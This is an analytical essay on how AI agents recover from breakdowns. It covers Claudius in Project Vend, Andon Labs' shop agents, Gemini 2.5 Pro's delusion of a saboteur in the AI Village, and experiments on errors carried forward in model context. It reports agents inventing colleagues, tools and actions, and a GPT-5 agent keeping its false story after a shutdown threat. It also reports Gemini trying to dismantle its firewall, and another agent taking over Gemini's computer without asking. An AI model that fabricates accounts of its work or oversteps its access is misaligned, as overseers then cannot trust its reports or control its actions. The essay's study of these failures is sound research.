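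Marks and colleagues use the episode only to explain the claim to be human. They don't discuss the recovery, so the second half of this sequence is an extension of their theory. They describe a related effect in training, where models trained to write insecure code can become malicious in unrelated situations, but not if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. On their account, writing insecure code on request suggests a character that is following instructions rather than a malicious one. Claudius's note similarly reframed its statements as those of an altered AI rather than a human. The comparison is loose, because training changes the model's weights and the note changed only what the model could read. Experiments on what shifts a model's persona within a conversation are a closer test, and a later section covers them.

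A more serious difficulty is that Claudius could instead have decided that the employees were playing a joke on it by pretending it was a computer program. That story would have suited April Fool's Day equally well and kept the human persona intact. A theory that fits both outcomes doesn't explain why the agent recovered, though it might explain why the agent, once it had begun to recover, described what had happened as it did. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

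A simpler explanation may be that the date caused the whole episode. Models' training data includes many examples of people playing tricks on 1 April, so Claudius might have behaved oddly because of the date and stopped when the joke was over. The abrupt ending would then need no special explanation. Anthropic says that no part of the episode was an April Fool's joke, but doesn't say how it established that. The timing also counts against the idea, because Claudius invented the conversation with Sarah on the afternoon of 31 March. If the scaffold used universal time, the agent's date would have changed at 5 p.m. in San Francisco, early enough to explain the overnight claims but perhaps not the conversation with Sarah. Sending urgent emails to a security team would also be an odd way to continue a joke.

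Coincidence is also plausible. If a two-day episode falls at random within a 30-day trial that includes 1 April, the chance that it touches that day is about 1 in 15. Replaying the agent's history with the dates moved to, say, the end of July would help distinguish these explanations. If Claudius still claimed to be human but recovered less often, that would suggest the date had helped it recover. If it never claimed to be human, that would suggest the date had caused the episode.

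### Phase two of Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept the shop running, opened others in New York and London, and changed the set-up over the following months. Anthropic described the results in December 2025.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Records | Notes | Also a customer database and reminders the agent could set for itself |
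| Stock | Often sold without checking costs | Purchase cost always visible |
| Web access | Search | Search and a browser |
| New requests | Quick, often unrealistic quotes | Prompt requires checks on price and delivery time |
| Other agents | None | A manager and an agent that made merchandise |

Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes. They might also make some fabrications less likely, since an agent that has to look something up has less reason to guess. But none of the listed changes deals directly with the agent's identity, and Anthropic's report mentions the blazer only as something from phase one. Anthropic also changed the model, the tools and the prompts without a clean break between the two phases, so if the problem did go away, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

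Claudius did get confused about who ran the business. During a vote on a name for the new manager agent, a member of staff persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and then suggested "Big Mihir", after Mihir, the colleague who had proposed the name. Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive. Unlike in April, people had to step in to end the confusion, and the project's overseers gave the job back to the agent they had chosen.

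The overnight exchanges about "eternal transcendence" between Claudius and its manager were closer to a breakdown. In one message, Claudius said the session had lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes and counted 27 notes "chronicling" the journey. If those notes existed, the agents had stored their rambling where they could read it again, just as Claudius had stored the invented meeting. The only remedy Anthropic mentions is firmer prompts, and it does not mention clearing the notes.

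### Andon Labs' other shops

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and agents based on six models. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) contains no case of an agent claiming to be human. The report isn't fully independent of Anthropic's account, because agents in several examples work for "Vendings and Stuff", the name Claudius chose for its business.

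Andon Labs had added a daily scheduled message prompting each agent to reflect on its goals and actions. The company uses the message to expose what the agents are trying to do, but it could also interrupt a breakdown, since the automatic reminder in Vending-Bench did not prompt reflection. The company gives no figures on whether it does. Andon Labs also monitors the agents' supposedly private notes, so the set-up still includes the kind of deception that Claudius discovered.

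Invented colleagues did reappear with an agent based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When Petersson asked it who made sure that prices were fair, it described a pricing team of four and, on request, named them. According to its written reasoning, it had no real names to give. Anthropic has published no comparable reasoning from Claudius about Sarah, so it is unclear whether Claudius invented her in the same way.

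An agent based on GPT-5 provides a closer parallel to the April Fool's explanation. It claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts for a human to approve. When Backlund accused it of lying, it said the tool ran on a hidden server, and it later gave the tool a name and a list of inputs. Backlund then threatened to replace its model or shut it down. The agent replied that it would stop preparing carts and send only product links, unless someone re-enabled the old procedure. This corrected its behavior without withdrawing the false claim. The agent had made up a tool during otherwise sensible work, which was not a breakdown, and it clearly changed course under outside pressure. Its reply again shows that an agent can correct its behavior while keeping to its earlier story.

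According to Andon Labs, most agents that give out false information apologise and correct themselves when someone challenges them. In one case, a Claude 4 Sonnet agent had been selling everything for $1 during a "happy hour", including a Tesla Cybertruck. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent worked out that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 in revenue, asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders. It could check the objection by adding up its orders, but Claudius had no comparable way to check whether it had a body.

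The company's 2026 ventures have produced many errors, but the published accounts describe no second identity crisis. Luna, an agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, has made false statements about what it had done there and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan, according to OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Advanced AI, a news site, reports that Luna once offered to "come by the studio". The offer resembles Claudius's promised deliveries, but nothing suggests that Luna persisted. Mona, which runs a café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and proposed cooking them in a high-speed oven. According to Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), it gave up the idea when staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

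Unlike Claudius, Luna also once corrected something it had made up. It told NBC News that it had ordered tea from a particular supplier and explained why the tea suited the shop. A few minutes later, according to Claw Times, it wrote to the broadcaster that the shop sold no tea and that it tended to make up plausible details under pressure in conversation. Luna had much less to explain away after those few minutes than Claudius had after a night of contracts, visits and security alerts.

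## Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village: two breakdowns ended by outside help

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, broke down twice in a public experiment called the AI Village, and both times others deliberately helped it. In July 2025 it mistook its own misclicks for signs that its computer was collapsing, until people stepped in. In June 2026, after it had spent weeks resisting an imaginary saboteur, about fifteen other agents persuaded it to check whether anything was really blocking its network connection. Outside contact clearly played a part in both recoveries, and the order in which the different kinds of help arrived gives some idea of which ones mattered.

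### How the Village agents remember

AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI systems can do, started the Village in April 2025 with four agents, and by June 2026 the Village had more than fifteen. Each agent has its own Linux computer, an email account and access to a group chat, and the public can watch. Staff set a new goal most weeks, such as organising an event, and otherwise send only a few messages. The agents worked two hours a day in early July 2025 and four by June 2026.

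According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the model receives three things before each action: basic information from AI Digest, the agent's own memory, and recent events, including chat messages and the agent's latest actions and thoughts. After every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to consolidate its memory. The agent writes down what it chooses to keep, the scaffold appends this entry to the memory, and a new session begins without the old one's history. When the memory gets too long, the agent has to shorten it while keeping as much as it can. The memory carries over from one goal to the next.

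Unlike in Vending-Bench, a session's turns disappear all at once, and the agent's notes are part of every prompt. A false belief that gets into the notes therefore appears in every prompt until the agent removes it.

By late November 2026, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, the agent had sent 43,181 messages and taken 358,414 actions on its computer in 2,038 active hours. Messages and actions combined, that is about 197 an hour, or 40 every 12 minutes. If Gemini consolidated each time the scaffold prompted it to, its context emptied roughly 100 times in a 20-hour week. At that rate, a delusion that lasted for weeks must have survived hundreds of resets, either because the memory preserved it or because the agent kept arriving at it again.

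### July 2025: misclicks and a plea for help

From 26 June 2025, the four agents competed to make the most profit from online merchandise shops. AI Digest later asked Gemini to write about the contest. The resulting article, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, includes corrections from staff who could see the agent's screen.

Gemini reported that the "Publish" button at Printful, a print-on-demand service, had stopped responding and that a drawing program opened whenever it tried to continue. It also reported losing access to its home folder, then its terminal (the window for typed commands), its browser and Gmail. According to staff, most of these "bugs" were Gemini's own mistakes. It tended to click in the wrong place or fill in a form incorrectly and then blame the system. The one exception they give is that the scaffold for its terminal did have a real fault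 at some point.

On 9 July, day 99 of the Village, Gemini published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI" on Telegraph, a site where anyone can post articles. Carrigan's *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs* quotes the post, in which Gemini described itself as "completely isolated" and unable to contact the administrators. In fact, it had already emailed the helpdesk and ignored the staff's reply. Its success in publishing the post was also evidence against its claim that its computer was in "advanced, cascading failure".

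The answer was already in Gemini's inbox while it was appealing for one publicly online. Staff don't explain whether Gemini opened the reply and dismissed it or never saw it. If it never saw the reply, the episode is weak evidence about whether information could have changed its mind.

### Message, diagnosis and restart

Two people helped Gemini the next day. Gemini later called both administrators, but only Zak was on the staff. The other was Larissa Schiavo, who worked with Eleos AI Research, an organisation concerned with whether AI systems could be conscious or suffer. She recounts in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she had met the agents in June, when she read one of their stories aloud in a San Francisco park.

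Carrigan, in *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, quotes Schiavo's log of the conversation. The log has no date in his excerpt, but the people, the contest and the broken terminal all match day 100. Put together with the times in Gemini's article, it gives this sequence (in UTC, seven hours ahead of California in summer):

| Time on day 100 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:01 | Schiavo greets Gemini in the chat, but it keeps checking Gmail |
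| By 18:11 | Zak and Schiavo remind it to come back to the chat |
| Between 18:11 and 18:13 | Gemini is "waiting on instructions" and confirms that its terminal works again |
| 18:13 | Gemini reports relief, and anxiety about lost time |
| 18:22 | Zak identifies the misclicks |
| Later, in Gemini's account | Full restart of the computer |

About nine minutes before Zak told Gemini what it was doing wrong, the terminal was already working and Gemini was expressing relief, so his diagnosis can't explain the change in tone. The greeting might explain it, but Gemini mentioned both the two people and the terminal as reasons for its relief. If this was the terminal fault that staff acknowledge, someone may have repaired it before the conversation, which would make part of the recovery an ordinary software repair. Neither account records when or how the terminal started working again.

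Friendly messages didn't get Gemini working again. At 18:13 it described itself as at a standstill, and it was waiting for the two people to tell it what to do. Schiavo also warns against taking models' self-reports at face value, so Gemini's reported relief is weak evidence of recovery.

Zak's diagnosis was specific enough to act on. Gemini wasn't correctly using get_pixel_coords_of_element, its tool for finding a button's position on the screen. The diagnosis gave Gemini both a new explanation for its trouble and a different way to click. The restart could have helped even if Gemini had learned nothing, because it would have closed programs that stray clicks had opened. It also gave Gemini a way to resume work while still believing that the computer had been broken until then.

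Gemini's article fits that last possibility rather well, because the agent had accepted the correction as one event in the story without applying it to the rest. Gemini reports Zak's diagnosis and calls the experience humbling, but still presents the earlier failures as bugs and blames "more bugs on other platforms" for what happened afterwards. The article ends by suggesting a donation to a browser stability project.

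Its work did improve for a while. Gemini remembered listing its T-shirt in a last-minute scramble, but staff said the listing went up five days before the contest ended. That would be about day 100 or 101, just after the plea in which Gemini said it could not create a product. AI Digest announced that the shop eventually took four orders, for $106 in revenue and $22 in profit, although Gemini had thought it had no customers.

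A summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* gives a gloomier ending, in which people intervened several times, new problems appeared faster than fixes, and Gemini never listed a product. The four orders show that the last claim is false. It is still plausible that people intervened several times, in which case the events of day 100 were only part of the help. The error is also a reason for caution about the June 2026 episode, because much of the published detail about it comes from another summary written by a model.

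### June 2026: the hostile adversary

Gemini kept blaming the computer, and so did other agents. In September 2025 the agents became so absorbed in documenting supposed bugs that they abandoned a debating contest, and 48% of the bugs they had reported could not be reproduced, according to a summary by AI Digest. Later that month, staff gave the agents a week to act as each other's therapists. After the others nudged Gemini about its repetitive messages, it stayed quiet for more than 100 minutes one day and more than 175 the next, though it sometimes went back to announcing that it was waiting silently.

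By June 2026, Gemini was attributing the bugs to an intelligent enemy working through its system, and it wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" listing what it considered proof. In the week before the rescue, when it was supposed to be playing computer games, it documented "systemic hostile attacks" 58 times and tried to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant peer-to-peer network, to publish the manifesto. It also kept repeating the phrase "The watch is unbroken."

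On 22 June, Shoshannah Tekofsky of the AI Village made helping Gemini the goal for every agent. In her message, which appears in full in AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), she told Gemini that staff had noticed it was struggling, and gave the other agents an address where they could see and control Gemini's computer. She told them to support only actions they believed would help and to stay true to what they thought was "logical and real", which ruled out humouring Gemini.

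In AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, Tekofsky writes that Gemini 2.5 Pro welcomed the others as reinforcements. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that it might be mistaken. Seconds later, Gemini 3.1 Pro started taking over Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer without asking, which was risky because Gemini 2.5 Pro believed an intruder was operating through its system. Gemini 2.5 Pro then thought it had spotted the adversary and decided to dismantle its firewall, the software that controls which network connections a computer accepts. Tekofsky doesn't say whether the takeover prompted this.

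GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 urged Gemini 2.5 Pro to leave the firewall alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 used therapeutic language, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told it bluntly that the enemy was in its head, and Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested playing a game instead. Opus 4.8 noticed that they were all crowding Gemini 2.5 Pro and proposed waiting for an answer.

When Gemini replied, it wanted to prove the attack with Firestarter, a firewall tool its developers had abandoned in 2005. Its private reasoning showed that it had chosen to work with the most hesitant agents. GPT-5.2 was willing to watch but wouldn't touch the firewall, and it pointed out that Firestarter was the wrong tool. Opus 4.8 also asked Gemini not to use it. This time Gemini agreed, and wrote that going straight to Firestarter would be "unscientific and potentially uncooperative".

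GPT-5.2, Opus 4.8 and others asked Gemini to run two commands before it changed anything: curl, which tests whether the computer can reach a web address by fetching it, and a simulated installation with apt-get, the program that installs software on many Linux systems. Meanwhile, GPT-5.4, which could see Gemini's screen, found that the Hyphanet download page loaded normally. Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked connections Gemini had pointed to were on ports 21, 22 and 113, where a firewall would normally refuse incoming traffic.

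Both commands succeeded. Gemini announced that this "conclusively" disproved the network blockade and that it was formally retracting its "hostile adversary" framework. It also adapted its motto, saying the watch was no longer solitary.

### Nine minutes or three hours

Tekofsky reports that the recovery took nine minutes. In its summary on the goal page, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives 16:00 as the time of the kickoff message and 17:04 as the time of the agents' arguments, and says the whole change took about three hours. These figures are compatible if the agents started work at 17:00 and the two durations have different end points.

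The agents probably started work at 17:00 UTC on 22 June. Binksmith's article, published six days earlier, gives their working hours as 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. in California, which is 17:00 to 21:00 UTC. The page for this goal records four hours of agent time. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) records an agent announcing its choice of game at 17:01 the next day. The Village later moved to a 9 a.m. start (16:00 UTC), but starting then on 22 June would leave an unexplained hour before the main exchange.

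| Time on 22 June (UTC) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | Kickoff message | Summary on the goal page |
| 17:00 | Agents start work | Inferred from working hours |
| 17:04 | Agents challenge the adversary theory | Summary on the goal page |
| About 17:09 | Gemini gives up the theory | Inferred from Tekofsky's nine minutes |
| 17:21 | Hyphanet installer runs cleanly | Summary on the goal page |
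| 17:36 | Hyphanet is running with two connected peers | Summary on the goal page |
| About 20:00 | Gemini has published material on Hyphanet | Inferred from the summary's three hours |

On this reading, Gemini dropped the theory in nine minutes and spent most of the three hours installing and using Hyphanet. Tekofsky may have posted the message stamped 16:00 before the agents woke up, or the stamp may be wrong. The chat records in AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which researchers can request, could settle this. They include a timestamp for every message, and the dataset's documentation treats these as authoritative. The documentation also warns that models wrote the summaries without seeing what happened inside the agents' computer sessions.

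The recovery took nine minutes, less than the average time between Gemini's consolidations, so its context probably emptied at most once during that period. The delusion had already persisted through hundreds of these resets, so the loss of old turns is a poor explanation for why the delusion ended that afternoon.

### Whether argument or test mattered more

The published accounts differ in emphasis. Carrigan's *When LLMs give each other therapy* credits Opus 4.8 with talking Gemini through its loop. Tekofsky also presents the session as therapy and doesn't mention the curl test. The summary on the goal page presents the tests as decisive, with the lesson that nobody had asked the right question, which was whether curl worked.

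Gemini gave the tests as its reason, but they provided little new information. Shortly before, it had searched the web for a graphical firewall tool and received a list of results, which would have been impossible on a computer cut off from the network. Gemini concluded that the wording of its search had got past an enemy who filtered by keyword. Since this theory treated failed connections as attacks and successful ones as escapes, Gemini could have explained away the curl result just as easily.

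The simulated installation was even weaker evidence. With the simulation option, apt-get works out what it would install from package lists already on the computer. It normally contacts no server, so the simulation would probably have succeeded during a real blockade. Gemini counted it as half of a conclusive disproof, so the strength of the evidence can't fully explain why Gemini changed its mind.

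Contradicting Gemini wasn't enough either. After several agents told it that there was no adversary, it looked for a tool to prove them wrong and for allies who might go along with it. The first visible change came when it decided to put off Firestarter. It still held its belief, but it had accepted someone else's view of how to investigate. When curl then worked in a test the group had proposed for this purpose, Gemini no longer treated success as a lucky escape.

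So the arguments probably mattered because they changed how Gemini interpreted the evidence, and the test because it gave Gemini a reason to concede. This would also explain why Gemini responded better than Claudius, which had no such test.

Gemini may instead have retracted out of simple agreeableness, because fifteen colleagues and a member of staff plainly wanted it to. According to AI Digest, Gemini agreed to 96% of a sample of 450 requests from other agents and carried out 88%. But other agents agreed to Gemini's own requests at almost the same rate, 97%, so it wasn't unusually compliant by Village standards, and it didn't give in the first time it was asked to retract.

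A replay could separate these explanations by giving some copies of Gemini only the test and others only the arguments. Controlled experiments on messages, covered later, come closer to this than the Village can. The public dataset contains Gemini's memories and actions but not its exact prompts, which AI Digest may release separately to vetted researchers.

### A better outlook and the same misclicks

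Gemini resumed work that afternoon. It published its retraction, titled "A New Doctrine", on Hyphanet, the network it had wanted to use for its manifesto, and then started a blog there. But this is little evidence of its own skill, because other agents were typing on its computer at the same time. Their keystrokes collided so often that Claude Opus 4.7 asked everyone except one designated agent to stop.

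The correction was in Gemini's memory at the end of the day, and Tekofsky found it still there a week later. Gemini accepted the Village's goals again instead of fighting its enemy, but it was no better at reaching them. It still misclicked and had strange ideas about how to solve technical problems, and it now blamed bugs instead of a saboteur. Binksmith mentions a standing instruction, which the scaffold gives only to Gemini models, to find an element's coordinates before every click. This is nearly the advice Zak gave in July 2025, and it evidently hadn't stopped the misclicking.

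In Vending-Bench, the failed restocking stopped being a problem once the goods arrived, but Gemini's clicks kept failing after each recovery, and each failure needed an explanation. Bugs are a less harmful explanation than an enemy, because an agent that suspects a bug can report it and move on. However, the trouble of July 2025 had also begun with bugs.

Gemini ran into serious trouble again within two days. It spent almost all of 24 June posting identical distress messages about a text-encoding error, until GPT-5.2 passed them on and an administrator came to help. That week's summary attributes Gemini's paralysis to a frozen computer, so the fault may have been real. The messages resemble the 2025 plea, but they don't seem to have mentioned an adversary.

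Several false alarms followed, which AI Digest lists in a summary by Claude Sonnet 5.5:

| Period in 2026 | What Gemini reported | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| July to October | An "unauthorized" serial was imitating its own | It had written the serial itself |
| November | All its code repositories had vanished (twice) | It had misread a list |
| After 11 November | Search and filters on the agents' new website were "completely broken" | It conceded that its testing method was flawed |

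The same summary contains the only direct statement about a relapse, that Gemini's retraction of the adversary theory "didn't hold for long". The statement comes with no date or example, and it seems at odds with Tekofsky's finding that the correction lasted at least a week. The relapse may have come later, or Gemini may have gone back to its old behaviour with the correction still in its memory. According to AI Digest, village agents who redesigned their own memories for an earlier goal concluded that "passive rules don't execute", which supports the second possibility. A sentence such as "there is no adversary" may have little effect unless something prompts the agent to use it when a click fails.

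The imitation serial most resembles the old delusion, because Gemini again suspected someone of acting against it. It withdrew that claim, as it did several others, but according to the summary it retracts only when someone shows it the logs. None of these scares seems to have gone on for weeks. That could be lasting progress, but Gemini also had help, since Claude Opus 4.8 checked and published its work for much of this period. The opening of Gemini's memory, as displayed in late November, describes its rejected code changes as its own public failures and doesn't mention an enemy.

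### Village agents that may have recovered unaided

No Village agent has a documented recovery as close to spontaneous as that of Gemini 2.0 Flash in Vending-Bench. The most likely early candidate is Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to AI Digest's *Holiday*, it spent three days in June 2025 examining Firefox's source code to fix a problem with its interface, and eventually succeeded. By then it had accidentally tweeted its password while looking for technical support. But it was working on the problem throughout, so this looks more like an inefficient repair than a recovery from a breakdown. Given the agent's record of misclicks, the bug may also have been another one.

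That October, Gemini's plan for an automated news service failed because it couldn't get the necessary logins. It asked for human help, and Zak answered that none was available for computer tasks. AI Digest reports that Gemini then switched to compiling the news by hand. Gemini had been stuck rather than deluded. Nobody solved the problem for it or suggested the simpler plan, but it learned from Zak's refusal that waiting was pointless.

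Recognising the problem did not always end it. During a long series of messages saying it would wait, Gemini wrote that it was in a loop and that the only way out was to act, not talk, but its next sentence was "I will wait." Automatic reminders also have a mixed record. In the week after Gemini's rescue, the scaffold sent DeepSeek-V3.2 six reminders to stop idling and work on its goal, so any effect of the earlier ones can't have lasted.

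Gemini 3.8 Flash, which joined later, is a better case of spontaneous recovery. During one goal it kept its own count of completed jobs and announced tens of thousands of them, most of which nobody had requested. It diagnosed the problem clearly only after that goal had ended. When a later goal put its work under outside review, it went back to genuine checking, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. Nobody seems to have tried to persuade it to change, but the new goal rewarded different behaviour, so the agent may have been responding to its incentives both times.

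Goal changes make it harder to find spontaneous recoveries in the Village. Most weeks, every agent gets a new task and often new collaborators, so an improvement on a Monday may be due only to the change. Short recoveries in the middle of a goal would be more informative, but they could easily happen inside a computer session, where they aren't visible to the models that write AI Digest's summaries.

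## Experiments on removing or correcting old turns

If an agent stays broken because it keeps reading its own bad turns, it should improve once they are removed. Researchers have tested this on tasks much simpler than running a shop. Some planted errors in a model's history to see whether it then made more, and others deleted or corrected old turns to see whether it made fewer. Planted errors usually do harm, but removing errors has helped in some experiments and hurt in others.

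### A running sum with planted errors

Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with an integer from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total that starts at 0. It must reply with only the new total.

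The example below uses three entries from their sample dictionary and an invented mistake at turn 2.

| Turn | Word and value | Correct history | History with a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alone, 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | fault, −19 | 27 | 37 |
| 3 (the model answers) | adult, 84 | should be 111 | should be 121 |

Sinha and colleagues score each turn by whether the model correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong. After the planted error, the right answer at turn 3 is therefore 121, and a reply of 119 counts as a new mistake. The score shows how errors lead to further errors, but not whether a model ever returns to the true total of 111.

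Sinha and colleagues tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model that got 99% of turns right throughout would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without one, since 0.99<sup>69</sup> ≈ 0.5. The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. Either the growing history was harder to use, or the mistakes in it were causing more mistakes.

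To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's real answers with artificial histories in the same format, each with a chosen share of wrong totals, and compared accuracy at turn 100. If a model does worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even though every earlier total is correct, the drop is due to the length of the history. If it does worse still when some of those totals are wrong, the extra loss is self-conditioning, since the number of turns is the same.

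| Models | Turn 100 with a correct history | Turn 100 as the share of errors rises |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, without thinking | Worse than at turn 1, but better in larger models | Accuracy keeps falling |
| Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, without thinking | Nearly perfect | Accuracy keeps falling |
| Qwen3 models with thinking | About the same as with errors | Stable, even when every earlier total is wrong |

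### Larger models, thinking and self-checks

Larger models handled long histories better, but they did no better when those histories were full of wrong totals. Sinha and colleagues found that self-conditioning increased with model size. They suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern their context contains, including a pattern of mistakes.

"Thinking" models are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers give two possible reasons why thinking protected the Qwen3 models. The training rewards finishing the task, so it may weaken the tendency to simply continue the text. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model considers each new turn more independently. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers.

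Ordinary models from the Gemma3 family still did worse as errors accumulated when they were asked to reason step by step, even when their history included worked reasoning for each turn. The researchers also told models to verify the previous total at every turn and, if necessary, to add up the whole history again. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text used up their context, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Thinking models from the Qwen3 family gained almost nothing. They overthought the check and sometimes made arithmetic errors while recalculating.

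Thinking also protects models less when the old mistake is a whole argument instead of a single number. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows accuracy on ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

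| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% |

The wrong drafts came from a few strong open models, so for most of the models tested this is not strictly self-conditioning. But a wrong draft is more like an agent's false belief than a wrong total is. A belief such as "The supplier took my money and sent nothing" comes with reasons, and a model that examines them may adopt some. Cheng and colleagues saw signs of this in a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24. Models given a wrong solution produced new ones that were closer to it in structure than those from models that hadn't seen it. Accuracy still fell on most tasks when the prompt plainly labeled the draft as wrong.

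Having the model revise the draft first worked better. On another set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 59% without a draft, 21% with a wrong draft, and 62% after revising the wrong draft. On science questions, the same method recovered only about half of the loss. The model has to read a bad argument to revise it, which probably limits how much revision helps.

Old errors are not always harmful, though. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at agents that had got past one error by themselves and then made another. They got past 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. Agents may learn from a history that includes both a mistake and its repair, in which case deleting it would remove a useful example. Some types of error may also be easy to fix every time.

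### Shorter windows in the sum task and in Vending-Bench

Sinha and colleagues also removed old turns by giving Gemma3 12B a sliding window, and the model stayed accurate for longer when the window was shorter. The method suits this task because the latest total sums up everything that came before. A shopkeeping agent has no such number and may need a supplier's address from 60 turns ago or the date it tried to restock.

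Vending-Bench gave a similar result despite this difference. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, five times each, and the agents with more memory did worse. Those with less memory didn't use their notes noticeably more to compensate. Performance also declined over time with the smallest window, so very long inputs can't be the only cause. But five runs per setting are few when results vary so much, and the comparison measures only business results, so it doesn't show whether agents with short windows broke down less often, recovered more often or simply traded better in the meantime.

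For each model, the two researchers also compared the average day when its context window filled up with the average day when it stopped selling.

| Model | Sales stopped (day) | Window full (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
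| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is weak, at 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that a growing context cannot by itself explain the failures. But the result depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without it, the correlation across the other eight models is about 0.81. Even that wouldn't prove that full windows cause failure, because an agent that writes more per simulated day also reaches the limit of 2,000 messages earlier in the simulation, and after that it can't sell anything.

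Whichever figure is better, it measures when agents failed and is little help in explaining how one might recover. By the time a long breakdown ends, the context window has often been full for a while and is losing old text at every turn. It would be more useful to compare when the first bad turn dropped out of the window with when the agent resumed work. The averages also hide individual recoveries. The figures of 50 and 47 days come from five runs, including the one in which the Gemini 2.0 Flash agent went back to selling.

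### An error that every new line copies

A short window can protect a model from a history full of scattered mistakes, but it can't restore a fact the model has already lost. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, studied the loss of facts with a ledger of up to 400 entries. For each entry, the model had to write a running count and some of the entry's details. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps on either of two computers.

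Serval then changed one of the model's own lines, at about step 100, so that the count was ten too high. For example, a line that should have read 101 now read 111. In all 20 runs the model continued from the false number with 112, 113 and so on, and the count was still ten too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later.

The whole history fit in the context window in these runs, so no turns dropped out. A sliding window of ten lines wouldn't have helped, because each new line copied the planted error and the original false line was no longer needed to sustain it. Ten lines after the error, every line in the window would have been ten too high, and the correct lines from before it would have been gone.

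A correct statement from outside did help. When Serval put a line with the last valid count before each new message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. In a harder test, a block of irrelevant text also came before every message. Over 200 steps, this had the following effects:

| Added to each message | Runs with a wrong count | Share of all lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
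| Irrelevant text only | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant text and the correct count | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant text and a neutral line of the same length | 19 of 20 | 43% |

The automatic reminder in Vending-Bench resembles the neutral line, because it contained no facts about the business that could have corrected a false belief.

Serval also tried giving the correct count only once, just after the first error. Of the 15 runs that went wrong, four recovered and stayed right until the end, four recovered and later relapsed, one returned to the right count only briefly, five never returned to it, and one went wrong too late to judge. In the five that never recovered, the model read the correct number and then continued from its own wrong one, so a single correction can fail when the history contradicts it. Serval ran the planted-error and reminder tests on only one small model, Qwen3-8B,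 with a trivial count, and the corrections came from a program that knew the answer, which few real agents have.

### Deleting the model's own messages

In a more direct test, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*) took real conversations between people and chatbots, kept the users' messages and replaced each chatbot reply with a short placeholder. Four models then answered the next message. Answer quality, as judged by GPT-5, fell only modestly. Replacing each old reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full text.

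When a user revealed a maths problem piece by piece, deleting the models' earlier replies made their answers more accurate, though still less accurate than when they got the whole problem at once. Some of the errors had developed in the same way as an agent's breakdown. In one example, a flawed argument persisted for several rounds until the model wrongly concluded that the problem was impossible.

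The researchers also had a second model check 729 of GPT-5.2's replies for errors carried over from GPT-5.2's earlier replies, and it flagged about 14%. For the 96 flagged replies in the three most common error categories, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The second model flagged none of the new answers, which suggests that the errors came from the content of the earlier replies and not their length. But a judge can hardly find a carried-over error once the reply it came from is gone. The researchers also regenerated only flagged answers, and some of these might not have been flagged on a second try even with the earlier replies left in place.

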